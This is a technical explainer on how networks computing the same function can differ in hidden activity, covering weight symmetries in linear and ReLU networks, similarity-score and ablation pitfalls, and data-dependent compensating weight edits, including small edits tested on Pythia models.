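Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden activity, and the same hidden activity can support different functions. This double dissociation of function and representation undermines two standard ways of comparing networks. In small random tasks, Braun and colleagues moved networks between different solutions and tested how well a fitted linear map could predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The accuracy depended more on the class of each solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic activity often includes irrelevant directions as well as relevant ones,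 so it predicts task-specific activity well, but the reverse prediction is poor even when the functions are identical.

Correlating similarity matrices worked no better for task-agnostic networks, where the scores drifted unpredictably during the walk. The scores were stable between task-specific networks, but a minimum-weight-norm network and a minimum-representation-norm network with the same function still did not match perfectly.

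### Why only parameter noise selects the hidden activity

Networks trained separately often develop similar hidden activity. Braun and colleagues considered three advantages that might explain this: low error on new data, resistance to noise in the inputs and resistance to noise in the weights.

Error on new data depends only on the network's outputs, which depend on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. If the smallest network also had to output 5 at (0, 1), c·b would have to equal 5, but a could still be any number except zero. Likewise, in the general theorem, the best solutions for a second dataset adjust the map in directions left unobserved in the first, and task-agnostic hidden activity is compatible with all of these solutions.

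Input noise works the same way. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every input raises the expected loss by

(σ²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖²,

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. In the smallest case this favours b = 0, so that noise in the second input never reaches the output, and again places no constraint on a. Minimizing the effect of input noise selects exactly the least-squares solutions, which include the elephant.

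Noise in the weights is different because it strikes the two layers separately. Add a small random error δ to a and another, ε, to c. The output on the training example becomes

(c + ε)(a + δ) = 1 + c·δ + a·ε + δ·ε.

The readout weight multiplies the error in the input weight, and the hidden activation multiplies the error in the readout weight. If both errors have variance σ², the mean squared error is σ²(a² + c²) + σ⁴. With a = c = 1, a² + c² is 2. With a = 10 and c = 0.1, the network computes the same function but a² + c² is about 100, so the same noise causes about fifty times the mean squared error.

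For larger networks, Braun and colleagues proved that the expected loss under suitably scaled weight noise grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that defines the minimum-representation-norm class. Minimizing the expected loss therefore forces task-specific hidden activity, but it does not determine the function on unseen inputs, because noise in a weight like b does not change the network's outputs on the training data.

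Resistance to weight noise is close to what optimization researchers call flatness, meaning the loss changes little when the weights do. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, proved that the flattest minima of linear networks are nearly balanced, with no drastic change in amplification from one layer to the next. But training with very small, noise-free steps need not reach these minima. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, recall that such training conserves a difference between adjacent layers, which in the smallest case is c² − a² − b². A network that starts at a = 2 with b and c at zero ends at about a = 2.06 and c = 0.49, while one that starts close to zero ends close to the minimum-weight-norm solution.

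Ziyin and Chuang also studied the random fluctuations that arise because ordinary training estimates each step from a few examples. They analysed deep linear networks with fixed matrices before and after the trainable layers, and added a term to the loss that approximates the effect of the fluctuations. At almost all minima of the plain loss, hidden activity does not match across networks. At the minima of the adjusted loss, every layer of every network has the same similarity matrix up to a constant factor, even if the networks received differently transformed inputs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, breaks the match. Similar hidden activity in two trained networks may therefore reflect their training method as much as their function.

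### The same tests in ReLU networks

No comparable formula exists for nonlinear networks in general, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recognize handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its similarity matrix grouped images by digit. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. This condition is weaker than data-preserving, because the outputs can change as long as the largest one stays largest. But they also obtained a task-agnostic matrix using transformations that preserve the function exactly. Theiss and colleagues later worked out such transformations in full for ReLU networks with redundant hidden neurons.

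The noise results broadly held for altered versions of eight trained networks. Input noise harmed only the networks with changed weights on unobserved input directions. Weight noise did not harm these, but it raised the test error faster in networks with rescaled, useless or duplicated neurons than in the originals. Of these three, the error rose most slowly with duplicated neurons, because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Braun and colleagues list the change on unobserved directions among those that preserve the function, but by the definitions used here it is only data-preserving, so noise in those directions reveals it.

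### Does different hidden activity mean a different mechanism?

Interpretability researchers already describe attention heads by matrix products alone, which don't change when an invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between the factors. No nonlinearity acts on the hidden neurons of a linear network either, so anyone who ignores such a matrix in an attention head should also ignore it here and treat two linear networks that differ only by one as having the same mechanism.

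Sun and Toneva build this tolerance into their test of whether two models share an interpretation, which measures how well a linear map can turn each model's hidden activity into the other's. They tried it on transformers they had built to check whether a list of ten numbers was a permutation of 1 to 10. The transformers used six known procedures, four that sort the list and two that count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting and counting procedures. Similarity up to a linear map can therefore reflect differences in algorithm, at least in models built to use known algorithms.

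Silencing the second hidden neuron of the cancelling network changes its output from x₁ to x₁ + x₂, while silencing the second neuron of the plain network changes nothing. This seems to count against the stronger view that a linear network's mechanism is just the matrix W₂W₁, which implies that two linear networks with the same function never differ in mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats differences of this kind as differences in how a system computes. It describes a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain, both built from noisy nonlinear units, that no number of input-output trials can distinguish at a fixed delay. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

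However, interventions on single neurons can also overstate how much two networks differ. He et al. measure a circuit's size by the smallest set of components that carries a given variable. In the plain network, one neuron carries x₁. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees changes only the coordinates, but both neurons then carry an equal share of x₁, so the measured circuit doubles in size.

Another argument for counting hidden differences is that they can affect what a network could later learn. Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable*, propose that neuroscientists study "representational plurality", in which different hidden geometries support the same behaviour but suit different further computations. New readout weights could recover x₂ from the hidden activity of the cancelling network but not from that of the plain one. The networks therefore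 differ in what they could easily learn next, but we learn little from this about how either produces its present output.

The most defensible distinction is between hidden differences that a change of coordinates removes and those that it does not. Invertible mixing changes only the coordinates of the hidden layer, so an interpreter can ignore it. The subtraction in the cancelling network is also a matter of coordinates. Replacing the first activation with the difference between the two gives hidden activations (x₁, x₂) and readout weights (1, 0), so nothing needs to cancel. But no choice of coordinates removes x₂ from the hidden layer, so what that layer contains really does differ from the plain network. This difference is hardly an extra step towards the output, though, because x₂ has zero readout weight in the new coordinates.

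The similarity matrix does not reliably show whether a weight change preserves the function. It changes under most invertible mixing, even when the function stays the same, and it can stay the same when the function changes, as it does in the smallest case when b goes from 0 to 3. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, by Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, reports a related failure in trained digit classifiers, where standard similarity scores did not reflect a deliberate change in the networks' internal organization.

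A researcher who recorded only the hidden activity of the cancelling network would find x₂ in both neurons and might well conclude that the output depends on it. The readout weights of 1 and −1 would correct this mistake, because they show that x₂ cancels. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns more generally that methods that decompose activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations rather than features that the model's computation uses.

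## ReLU networks with redundant hidden neurons

The invertible mixing that preserves a linear network's function mostly fails with a ReLU between the layers, because no later matrix can recover the negative values that ReLU has turned into zeros. Theiss and colleagues found that the hidden activity of a nonlinear network can still vary a great deal while its function stays the same on every input, provided the network has more hidden neurons than its function needs.

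They study networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ aⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ, bⱼ and aⱼ are the input weights, bias and readout weights of neuron j, and σ is the nonlinear function, here ReLU unless stated otherwise.

### Zero, duplicate and linear groups

A zero group is a set of neurons with the same input weights and bias whose readout weights add up to zero. Two neurons that both compute ReLU(x − 2), with readout weights of 4 and −4, form such a group. Their contributions cancel at every input. At x = 5, for example, they are 12 and −12. The smallest zero group is a single neuron with a readout weight of zero, such as the second neuron of the three-neuron network.

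A duplicate group replaces one neuron with several copies whose readout weights add up to the original neuron's. For example, 3·ReLU(x) becomes 1·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x). These weights can also have opposite signs, such as 5 and −2.

These two kinds of group work with any nonlinear function, but a linear group relies on the ReLU identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. It contains neurons whose input weights and biases have opposite signs, and its readout weights sum to zero. For example, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with readout weights of 1 and −1, together produce 3 at x = 3 and −3 at x = −3.

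Adding this pair alone would change the function, so the contributions of several linear groups have to cancel. A second pair, ReLU(1 − x) and ReLU(x − 1) with readout weights of 1 and −1, produces 1 − x. The two pairs sum to x + (1 − x) = 1 at every input, and a neuron with a constant activation of 1 and a readout weight of −1 cancels this constant. Linear groups are also possible with GELU and SiLU, smoother functions that many transformers use in place of ReLU.

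Linear groups can also turn a network's neurons around without leaving any extra ones behind. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x).

The function bends at three points and each neuron can produce only one bend, so neither network has a redundant neuron. But the two networks compute f(2) = 0 differently. In the left-hand network, the activations are 3, 2 and 1, and the readout weights make them cancel (3 − 4 + 1 = 0). In the right-hand network, all three activations are 0. Removing the first neuron therefore changes f(2) to −3 in the left-hand network but leaves it at 0 in the right-hand one.

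### Three operations on hidden activity

A neuron's feature is its list of activations across the inputs. On x = 1, 2 and 4, the feature of ReLU(x) is (1, 2, 4). A duplicate group repeats an existing feature. A zero group adds a new feature, plus a copy for each further neuron in the group. A linear group adds two new features, one for each direction. Ordinary rescaling multiplies a feature by a positive number. Theiss and colleagues proved that any sequence of the symmetries they list reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features, or undoing these operations.

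A network can add a feature without adding neurons, because a neuron with a readout weight of zero can switch to computing a new feature. The second neuron did this when its bias moved to +1. The useless and duplicated neurons in Braun and colleagues' simulations are the simplest cases of adding and duplicating features.

### When two networks are equivalent

Two networks are symmetry-equivalent if some sequence of the listed changes turns one into the other. Searching for such a sequence would be laborious, so Theiss and colleagues derived a direct test. It starts from the identity

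ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2,

which splits each neuron into a V-shaped part and a straight part. The V-shaped part is the same whichever way the neuron faces.

The test groups neurons by threshold, the point, line or surface where they switch on or off. For each threshold, it multiplies each neuron's readout weights by the length of the vector (w, b) and sums the results. It also sums the straight parts of all the neurons, together with any constant neurons. Two ReLU networks are symmetry-equivalent exactly when they have the same total at every threshold and the same sum of straight parts.

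With a single input, the totals match exactly when the changes of slope match. The slope of the three-neuron network, 3·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(x − 2) + 5·ReLU(x − 10), changes by 3 at x = 0, by 0 at x = 2 and by 5 at x = 10. Its straight parts add up to (3x + 5(x − 10))/2 = 4x − 25. Splitting the first neuron into copies with readout weights of 1 and 2 preserves both the changes of slope and this sum. Flipping the first neuron to 3·ReLU(−x) keeps the changes of slope but makes the straight parts add up to x − 25, so the new network fails the test. It computes a different function, with f(1) = 0 instead of 3.

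Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list contains every change that preserves a function, but a short argument shows that it does for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The function's bends determine the total at each threshold, and subtracting the V-shaped parts from the function leaves the sum of the straight parts. Any two such networks that agree on every input therefore pass the test. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* proves a similar result for networks whose inputs are never negative, and *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) also covers pairs of opposite neurons that together produce a linear function.

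The argument holds only if x can take any value. If x only ranges from −1 to 1, the neuron ReLU(x + 5) is linear over the whole range, because it bends at x = −5. Grillo and Montúfar use neurons like this in their proofs, with bends outside the region of interest.

A more serious limit is that the listed changes all take place within one hidden layer, so they cannot change a network's depth. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that two networks with different numbers of hidden layers can compute the same function. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are equal for every x, but the first applies its two ReLUs in successive layers and the second applies them in the same layer.

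### Essential and auxiliary geometry

Theiss and colleagues call a threshold essential if its total is not zero. Every symmetry-equivalent network must have at least one neuron at each essential threshold, but it may have neurons at any number of other thresholds as well. The representational similarity matrix HᵀH is a sum of one table per neuron, so it splits in the same way:

HᵀH = (tables from neurons at essential thresholds) + (tables from all other neurons).

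The first part is the essential geometry and the second is the auxiliary geometry. In the three-neuron network, the thresholds at 0 and 10 are essential and the one at 2 is not. For the inputs x = 1, 2 and 4, the first neuron contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the similarity of the first and second inputs, 1 × 4 = 4 to that of the first and third, and 2 × 4 = 8 to that of the second and third. The third neuron outputs zero on all three inputs, so it contributes nothing.

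With a bias of +1, the second neuron has activations of 2, 3 and 5. Its contributions to the same three entries are 6, 10 and 15, already larger than the essential ones. Multiplying its input weight and bias by 10 raises them to 600, 1,000 and 1,500. The neuron then accounts for almost all of the similarity matrix, even though it has no effect on the output.

Rescaling can give every feature in either part any positive weight. Hidden activity alone is not enough to distinguish the two parts, because the totals that define them depend on the readout weights.

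### Six ways to compute XOR

XOR is a standard small task with four inputs, (±1, ±1), labelled 1 if the two numbers have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR from random initial weights, and 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². Clustering sorted these 296 into six types of solution, each with 25 to 88 networks. The six types form two families of three, depending on which diagonal of the square formed by the four inputs the neurons' thresholds run along.

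Rescaled to whole numbers, one solution from each family is

A: 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1

B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1

where a positive output stands for label 1.

| Input | Hidden activations in A | Hidden activations in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 2, 4 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 4, 2 | −1 |

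The two networks agree on the data but compute different functions. At (0, 0), for example, A outputs −1 and B outputs 1. Their similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated (about −0.03 across the six pairs of different inputs). This might only be because the networks compute different functions.

Adding a third neuron to A, with activation 10·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and a readout weight of zero, leaves the network's output unchanged on every possible input. But the enlarged network's similarity matrix has a correlation of about −0.02 with A's matrix and above 0.999 with the matrix of B, which computes a different function.

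Theiss and colleagues built their examples the same way, by adding a neuron from the opposite family and then duplicating and rescaling it. Separating the essential geometry from the auxiliary geometry identifies the cause, because the essential part of the enlarged network is still A's matrix. But they built these wide networks by hand, so the example shows only that such a mismatch is possible, not that training tends to produce it.

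### How far the similarity score can move

Neuroscientists often compare a network's similarity matrix with a reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. A common score is the correlation between the two matrices' entries for pairs of different inputs. Theiss and colleagues proved that when the reference and the function the network computes are fixed, each added hidden neuron widens the range of attainable scores until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, but not on what the network computes.

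The theorem requires that rescaling preserve the function, which holds for ReLU and for leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope below zero. The entries of the reference also cannot all be equal. The width of the limiting range depends on the inputs. If they are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1, scores can get arbitrarily close to both −1 and 1 for every reference. P inputs can be affinely independent only if P is at most one more than the number of values in each input, which is easy to satisfy for images because they have thousands of pixels.

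With affinely independent inputs, the full range is available at every width of at least

N* + P(P − 1)/2 − 1,

where N* is the smallest number of hidden neurons in any symmetry-equivalent network. The proof shows where the number comes from. For any two of the inputs, one can choose weights that make a neuron equally active on both and silent on the rest. With a readout weight of zero, this neuron raises a single entry of the similarity matrix and leaves the function alone. There are P(P − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, and since a correlation does not depend on the overall level of the entries, the lowest one needs no neuron.

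Therefore, 44 spare neurons are enough for ten inputs, and 4,949 are enough for 100. For a large set of test images, this number is far more than most layers have, although a narrower network may come close for a particular reference. Matching another ReLU network takes far fewer spare neurons. If the reference comes from a ReLU network with L hidden neurons, L spare neurons are enough to bring the score arbitrarily close to 1, even without affine independence.

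When the inputs do depend on one another, the limit can be much tighter. For example, with inputs −1, 0 and 1, no ReLU network has a positive correlation with a reference in which −1 and 1 resemble each other but neither resembles 0. This is because a neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, where its activation is the average of the other two.

Some researchers argue that separately trained networks resemble each other because harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues reply that harder tasks need not have fewer solutions if networks grow with their tasks, because the extra neurons restore the freedom that the harder task removes.

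### Choosing the smallest weights

As in the linear case, preferring small weights can remove much of this freedom. One way is to choose, among all symmetry-equivalent networks of a given width, those with the smallest sum of squared weights, counting biases. In these networks, a neuron with a readout weight of zero must also have zero input weights and bias, because nonzero values would add to the sum without affecting the output. This removes the auxiliary geometry. For each remaining neuron, the length of (w, b) equals the length of its readout weights.

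In the three-neuron network, the first neuron's input and readout weights change from 1 and 3 to √3 each, which lowers its share of the sum from 10 to 6. The second neuron's share falls from 5 to 0, and the third's from 126 to about 100.5. After balancing, the weight of each feature in the similarity matrix depends on the same total that determines its contribution to the function, so Theiss and colleagues describe the result as weighting features by their importance to the computation. This measure of importance is imperfect because biases count towards the sum, so measuring the inputs from a different zero point can change the weighting even when the biases compensate and the network's outputs stay the same.

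The smallest weights select a single similarity matrix if two conditions hold. First, it must be possible, with the available neurons, to reproduce the network's linear part by splitting the total at each essential threshold into nonnegative shares between neurons facing opposite ways. Second, the linear parts at different thresholds must be linearly independent, so that reversing neurons at one threshold cannot compensate for reversing them at another. Adding neurons then does not change the selected matrix. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions.

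The tent function fails the second condition, since (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1) = 0. With three to five neurons, two different similarity matrices tie for the smallest weights, one for each direction. With six or more, a continuous family of matrices ties. Choosing the smallest weights therefore doesn't favor the network whose neurons cancel at x = 2 over the one whose neurons are all inactive there.

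The other rule from the linear case, which minimizes hidden activations on the data plus readout weights, sometimes has no solution. The third neuron of the three-neuron network outputs zero on x = 1, 2 and 4, so scaling up its input weight and bias while shrinking its readout weight always lowers the total, which never reaches a minimum.

As in the linear case, training may not reach these minima, and weight decay trades off training error against weight size.

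### The same activations with different causal roles

The examples so far preserve the function but change the hidden activity. A group of duplicate neurons also allows a weight change that preserves both. For example, if two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x) and have readout weights of 1 and 2, changing those weights to 0 and 3 keeps the output at 3·ReLU(x). Neither neuron's activation changes on any input, so the change is activation-preserving, the strictest of the four kinds.

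Ablation nevertheless gives different results, as the outputs at x = 4 show:

| Readout weights | Intact | First neuron removed | Second neuron removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 and 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 and −2 | 12 | −8 | 20 |

Removing the first neuron affected the output before the weight change but not after it. The third row shows that weight changes can make a single neuron's effect arbitrarily large, in either direction, without changing the function or the activations. All three networks look identical under any method that compares only hidden activity, so matching activations does not establish which parts of a network cause its output.

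The essential geometry does not show which neurons affect the output either, because the essential part is defined by thresholds, not individual neurons. If two neurons share a threshold and have readout weights of 0 and 3, the first has no effect on the output but still counts towards the essential part.

Theiss and colleagues point out that their rule of choosing the smallest weights lets copies of a neuron split their contribution in any way, as long as no two shares have opposite signs. For a total contribution of 3, shares of 1 and 2 give a sum of squared weights of 2 + 4 = 6 after balancing, and shares of 0 and 3 give 0 + 6 = 6. These two splits also have equal similarity matrices. Of the three splits considered here, the rule excludes only 5 and −2, whose squared weights sum to 14.

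Whether the mechanism has changed depends on what counts as a part. If an interpreter treats the two copies as one unit with a readout weight of 3, removing that unit gives 0 in all three networks, and the differences between the networks matter no more than the choice between equivalent matrices inside an attention head. This seems to better describe how the network computes 3·ReLU(x), because nothing in the function distinguishes one copy from the other. But it requires looking at the readout weights and grouping neurons before ablating them. A researcher who removes neurons one at a time would conclude that the first neuron is necessary in one network and useless in another.

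## Weight changes that cancel only on a given batch of inputs

In the three-neuron network, the third readout weight could go from 5 to −7 because its neuron was silent on the data. Weights in constant use can also change without affecting the outputs on a dataset, provided that other weights compensate. A network with two identical tanh neurons is enough to show this:

f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(x).

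Both input weights and both readout weights are 1, and there are no biases. At x = 1 each neuron has an activation of 0.762, so the output is 1.523. Raising the second neuron's input weight to 2 raises its activation to 0.964. To keep the output at 1.523, the first neuron must now contribute 1.523 − 0.964 = 0.559, which takes a readout weight of 0.559/0.762 = 0.734. The new network is

0.734·tanh(x) + tanh(2x).

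The new network matches the old one at x = 1, but at x = 3 its output is 1.731 instead of 1.990, and at x = 0.5 it is 1.101 instead of 0.924.

Changing only the input weight would raise the output at x = 1 to 1.726, and changing only the readout weight would lower it to 1.321. A researcher who tested the weights one at a time would correctly conclude that both matter, but would miss that making both changes together leaves the output at x = 1 the same. The combined change still alters the hidden activity at x = 1, whereas the change from 5 to −7 altered no activation on any input.

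### The compensating-neuron recipe

In September 2026 Zhao and colleagues gave a closed-form recipe for such changes in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. It works for any batch with fewer inputs than the layer has hidden neurons. Let the layer have H neurons, let each input consist of n numbers and each output of m, and put the k inputs of the batch side by side in a matrix X. With input weights W and readout weights V, the outputs on the batch are

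Y = V·σ(WX).

The recipe has three steps:

- Choose k neurons as compensators, and write their activations on the k inputs into a k × k table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input.
- Change the input weights and readout weights of the other H − k neurons in any way at all.
- Leave the compensators' input weights alone, subtract the other neurons' new contribution from Y, and multiply the remainder by A⁻¹. The result is the compensators' new readout weights.

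The last step requires A to be invertible, so no compensator's row of activations can be a linear combination of the others. Since the compensators keep their input weights, A stays the same however much the other neurons' weights change.

Protecting x = 1 and x = 3 together takes two compensators, so the tanh network needs a third neuron. Let it compute tanh(x/2), with a readout weight of 0. If the second neuron's input weight again rises to 2, the first and third readout weights, v₁ and v₃, have to satisfy

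0.762·v₁ + 0.462·v₃ = 0.559 (for x = 1)

0.995·v₁ + 0.905·v₃ = 0.990 (for x = 3).

The only solution is v₁ = 0.212 and v₃ = 0.861. The outputs at x = 1 and x = 3 do not change, but the output at x = 2, which is not constrained, falls from 1.928 to 1.859. It would have fallen to 1.707 if only the output at x = 1 had been constrained. If the third neuron had been another copy of tanh(x), the two rows of A would have been equal, and no readout weights could have satisfied both equations.

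Each neuron that is free to move has n input weights and m readout weights, so the recipe leaves (H − k)(m + n) numbers free. That is two numbers in both tanh examples.

These changes form a data-dependent group action, so they can be chained and undone while the batch stays fixed. Moving the second neuron's input weight from 1 to 2 and then to 3 gives the same network as moving it directly to 3, and moving it back to 1 restores the first readout weight to 1. This fails if the batch changes midway. If the second neuron's input weight moves from 1 to 2 with the output at x = 1 held fixed, then back to 1 with the output at x = 3 held fixed, the first readout weight ends at 0.739 instead of 1.

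Zhao and colleagues also proved a partial converse. It applies to any smooth family of weight changes that starts from no change, preserves the outputs on the batch throughout, keeps A invertible and leaves all weights outside some bounded region unchanged. The final change in such a family can be split into finitely many steps, each of which alters at most k + 1 neurons and preserves their combined output. With one protected input, for example, each step alters at most two neurons.

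### An earlier construction for one input

The recipe extends a construction that protects a single input. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, multiplied the input weights by any invertible matrix g, which changes the hidden activations on x from a = σ(Wx) to b = σ(gWx). They then corrected the readout weights:

V′ = V·R_a·R_b⁻¹.

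Here R_z is a rotation scaled by the length of z, with z as its first column. R_b⁻¹ sends b to the vector (1, 0, …, 0), and R_a sends that vector to a, so the readout weights V are still multiplied by a. In the two-neuron tanh network, doubling the second input weight changes a = (0.762, 0.762) to b = (0.762, 0.964), and the correction changes the two readout weights to 0.769 and 0.973. The output at x = 1 is still 1.523, but the output at x = 3 changes to 1.738.

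In a linear network, the inverse of g would undo the mixing for every input. Here the correction depends on x, so the network's function changes at other inputs. The 2022 paper bounds how steeply the new function can vary, which limits how much it can differ from the old one near the protected input. Some difference was intended, because the goal was to build ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are combined. Networks related by an exact symmetry always give the same output, so combining them gains nothing. In preliminary experiments, ensembles built with the new changes better resisted some adversarial attacks (inputs altered to cause mistakes).

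The construction does not extend to larger batches with common activation functions. It would need tables of activations to stay invertible after any mixing, which tanh does not guarantee. Suppose two neurons receive total inputs of (0.203, 0.424) on one example and (0.424, 1.099) on another. These two rows are not proportional, but tanh turns them into (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), which are, so the table of activations is not invertible. Sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and leaky ReLU can fail in the same way. The 2026 recipe avoids the problem by leaving the compensators' input weights unchanged.

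### Finding the changes automatically

Deriving symmetries by hand for each new architecture is slow, so Zhao and colleagues also trained a neural network to find them. It takes the current weights and a step, and returns new weights. Training penalizes it if the new weights change the original network's outputs on the batch, if two successive steps give different weights from the single combined step, or if the weights barely move. The penalties apply to very small steps as well as larger ones. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the errors of small steps add up to an output error that grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled.

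In a first check against known symmetries, the method found mixing in a linear network and rescaling in a ReLU network. A separate solver, limited to changes that depend linearly on the weights, found one rescaling per hidden neuron in ReLU networks, giving three independent directions in a network with three hidden neurons and eight in a network with eight.

For the data-dependent tests, the closed-form recipe was withheld from training. The errors below are relative to the typical size of the outputs. Each is the median, across five training runs, of the 95th percentile over many random changes.

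| Network | Protected inputs | Typical change in the edited weights | Error on protected inputs | Error on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, one compensator | 1 | 12% | 0.004% | 11% |
| Sigmoid, two compensators | 2 | 6.4% | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| Tanh, two hidden layers of 16 | 24 | 1.5% | 0.08% | 0.36% |
| GELU, two hidden layers of 16 | 24 | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.55% |

With one protected input, the error on fresh inputs is about 2,500 times the error on the protected one, so the learned change is specific to its batch. In the larger networks, the ratio is only about four to six. This could be because there were 24 protected inputs or because the weights moved much less, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. The larger networks were also harder in general, and only two of the five runs for each activation function met all the accuracy targets set beforehand. Compensation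 can still work across layers in these networks, since the method edited the first and last weight matrices and left the middle one fixed.

Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B are pretrained language models with about 160 million and one billion weights. For these models, each token position counts as a separate input. On a fixed passage of 16 tokens, the method edited the input weights and bias of one neuron in a feedforward layer of Pythia-1B, along with the readout weights of 16 compensators. The edited weights affect the rest of the model only through that layer's output, so preserving the layer's output on the passage also preserves the model's output on it.

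The edits changed the selected weights by about 0.07%. On the protected passage, the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, moved by 0.00015%. Random edits of similar size moved them 129 times as much, and keeping the change to the input weights without the compensation moved them 49 times as much. Solving for the readout weights directly did hardly better than the learned edit, so most of the remaining error is probably rounding. On the rest of the article and on other articles, the same edits moved the logits about 14 or 15 times as much as on the passage, but still only by 0.002%.

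The advantage was much smaller in Pythia-160M with eight protected tokens, where random edits did only 3.5 times as much damage as the learned ones. The results from the two models show that such directions exist near pretrained weights. But the edits were so small that the results give little evidence of how far one could move the weights in such a direction before the model worked differently.

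### What happens as the batch grows

Each additional protected input requires another compensator, which leaves one fewer neuron that can change freely and removes m + n free parameters. None remain once there are as many protected inputs as hidden neurons. A transformer layer with 8,192 hidden neurons would reach that point after 8,192 tokens, about the length of a long book chapter, so no exact change from this family could protect a whole training set.

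Other exact changes remain possible with more protected inputs. The recipe freezes the compensators' input weights, but these can change too, as long as A stays invertible. For example, a layer with 100 neurons, ten numbers per input and one output has 1,100 weights, and each protected input imposes only one equation on them.

| Protected inputs | Free numbers in the recipe | Idle directions in total (at least) |
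|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,089 | 1,099 |
| 50 | 550 | 1,050 |
| 99 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | – | 600 |

This agrees with a result Yaim Cooper proved in 2018. As Zhao and colleagues recount it, the weight settings that minimize an overparameterized network's loss usually form a set whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of data points. The tanh network with 24 protected inputs is another example. It had more protected inputs than neurons in either hidden layer, but the method could edit 96 weights and had to preserve only 48 output numbers, so at least 48 directions were idle.

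Even this count can overstate the number of constraints, because it treats every input as a new one. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where its function is linear. Grigsby and colleagues showed that, for most weight settings, n + 1 well-spread inputs in one region impose all the constraints that inputs in that region can impose. In the three-neuron network, two inputs between x = 2 and x = 10 are enough, and adding more from that interval would not remove any idle directions.

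The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the number of independent weight directions that change the outputs on a batch correlates with the complexity of the learning task. For corrupted or highly random inputs, this number may reach its maximum. The weights are then almost surely locally identifiable, meaning that any small change other than rescaling would alter the outputs on the batch. Ordinary data is more regular, so it may allow more weight changes that leave those outputs the same.

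Exact preservation is also a stricter demand than most researchers would make. Some changes to readout weights are exact on any number of inputs if the hidden activations are linearly dependent on all of them, and near-dependence is enough for an approximate version. On inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, tanh is almost a straight line, so tanh(2x) is almost exactly twice tanh(x). In the two-neuron network, one can then raise the second input weight to 2 and lower the first readout weight from 1 to 0.02:

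0.02·tanh(x) + tanh(2x).

At all of the infinitely many inputs in the interval, the output changes by less than 0.001, compared with values of up to 0.2. In a network this small, the recipe gives no weight change that preserves the output exactly on even two protected inputs. Yet this approximate change takes the network from two neurons that contribute equally to the output to one that contributes nearly all of it. At x = 3, far outside the interval, the output drops from 1.990 to about 1.020.

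## Removing weight directions that do not affect outputs on the training data

Many weight changes leave a network's outputs on its data unchanged. In a 2024 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed describing the network in a way that none of these changes affects. Interpretability researchers already do this for attention heads, where the architecture guarantees degeneracy. The proposal extends the approach to degeneracy that a particular network has acquired in training.

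Singular learning theory gives the reason to expect a lot of acquired degeneracy. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It predicts that learning favours solutions with more idle directions, and that these solutions do better on new data. If this holds for neural networks, those that generalize well should have many idle directions beyond the few per cent that exact symmetries account for. A description of such a network without these directions should have fewer variables and connections, which researchers can test.

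### Counting the weights that matter

Singular learning theory measures degeneracy by how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "good" tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss exceeds its minimum by less than ε. The local learning coefficient λ is the power of ε with which this volume shrinks:

λ = ε·d log V(ε)/dε, in the limit as ε goes to 0.

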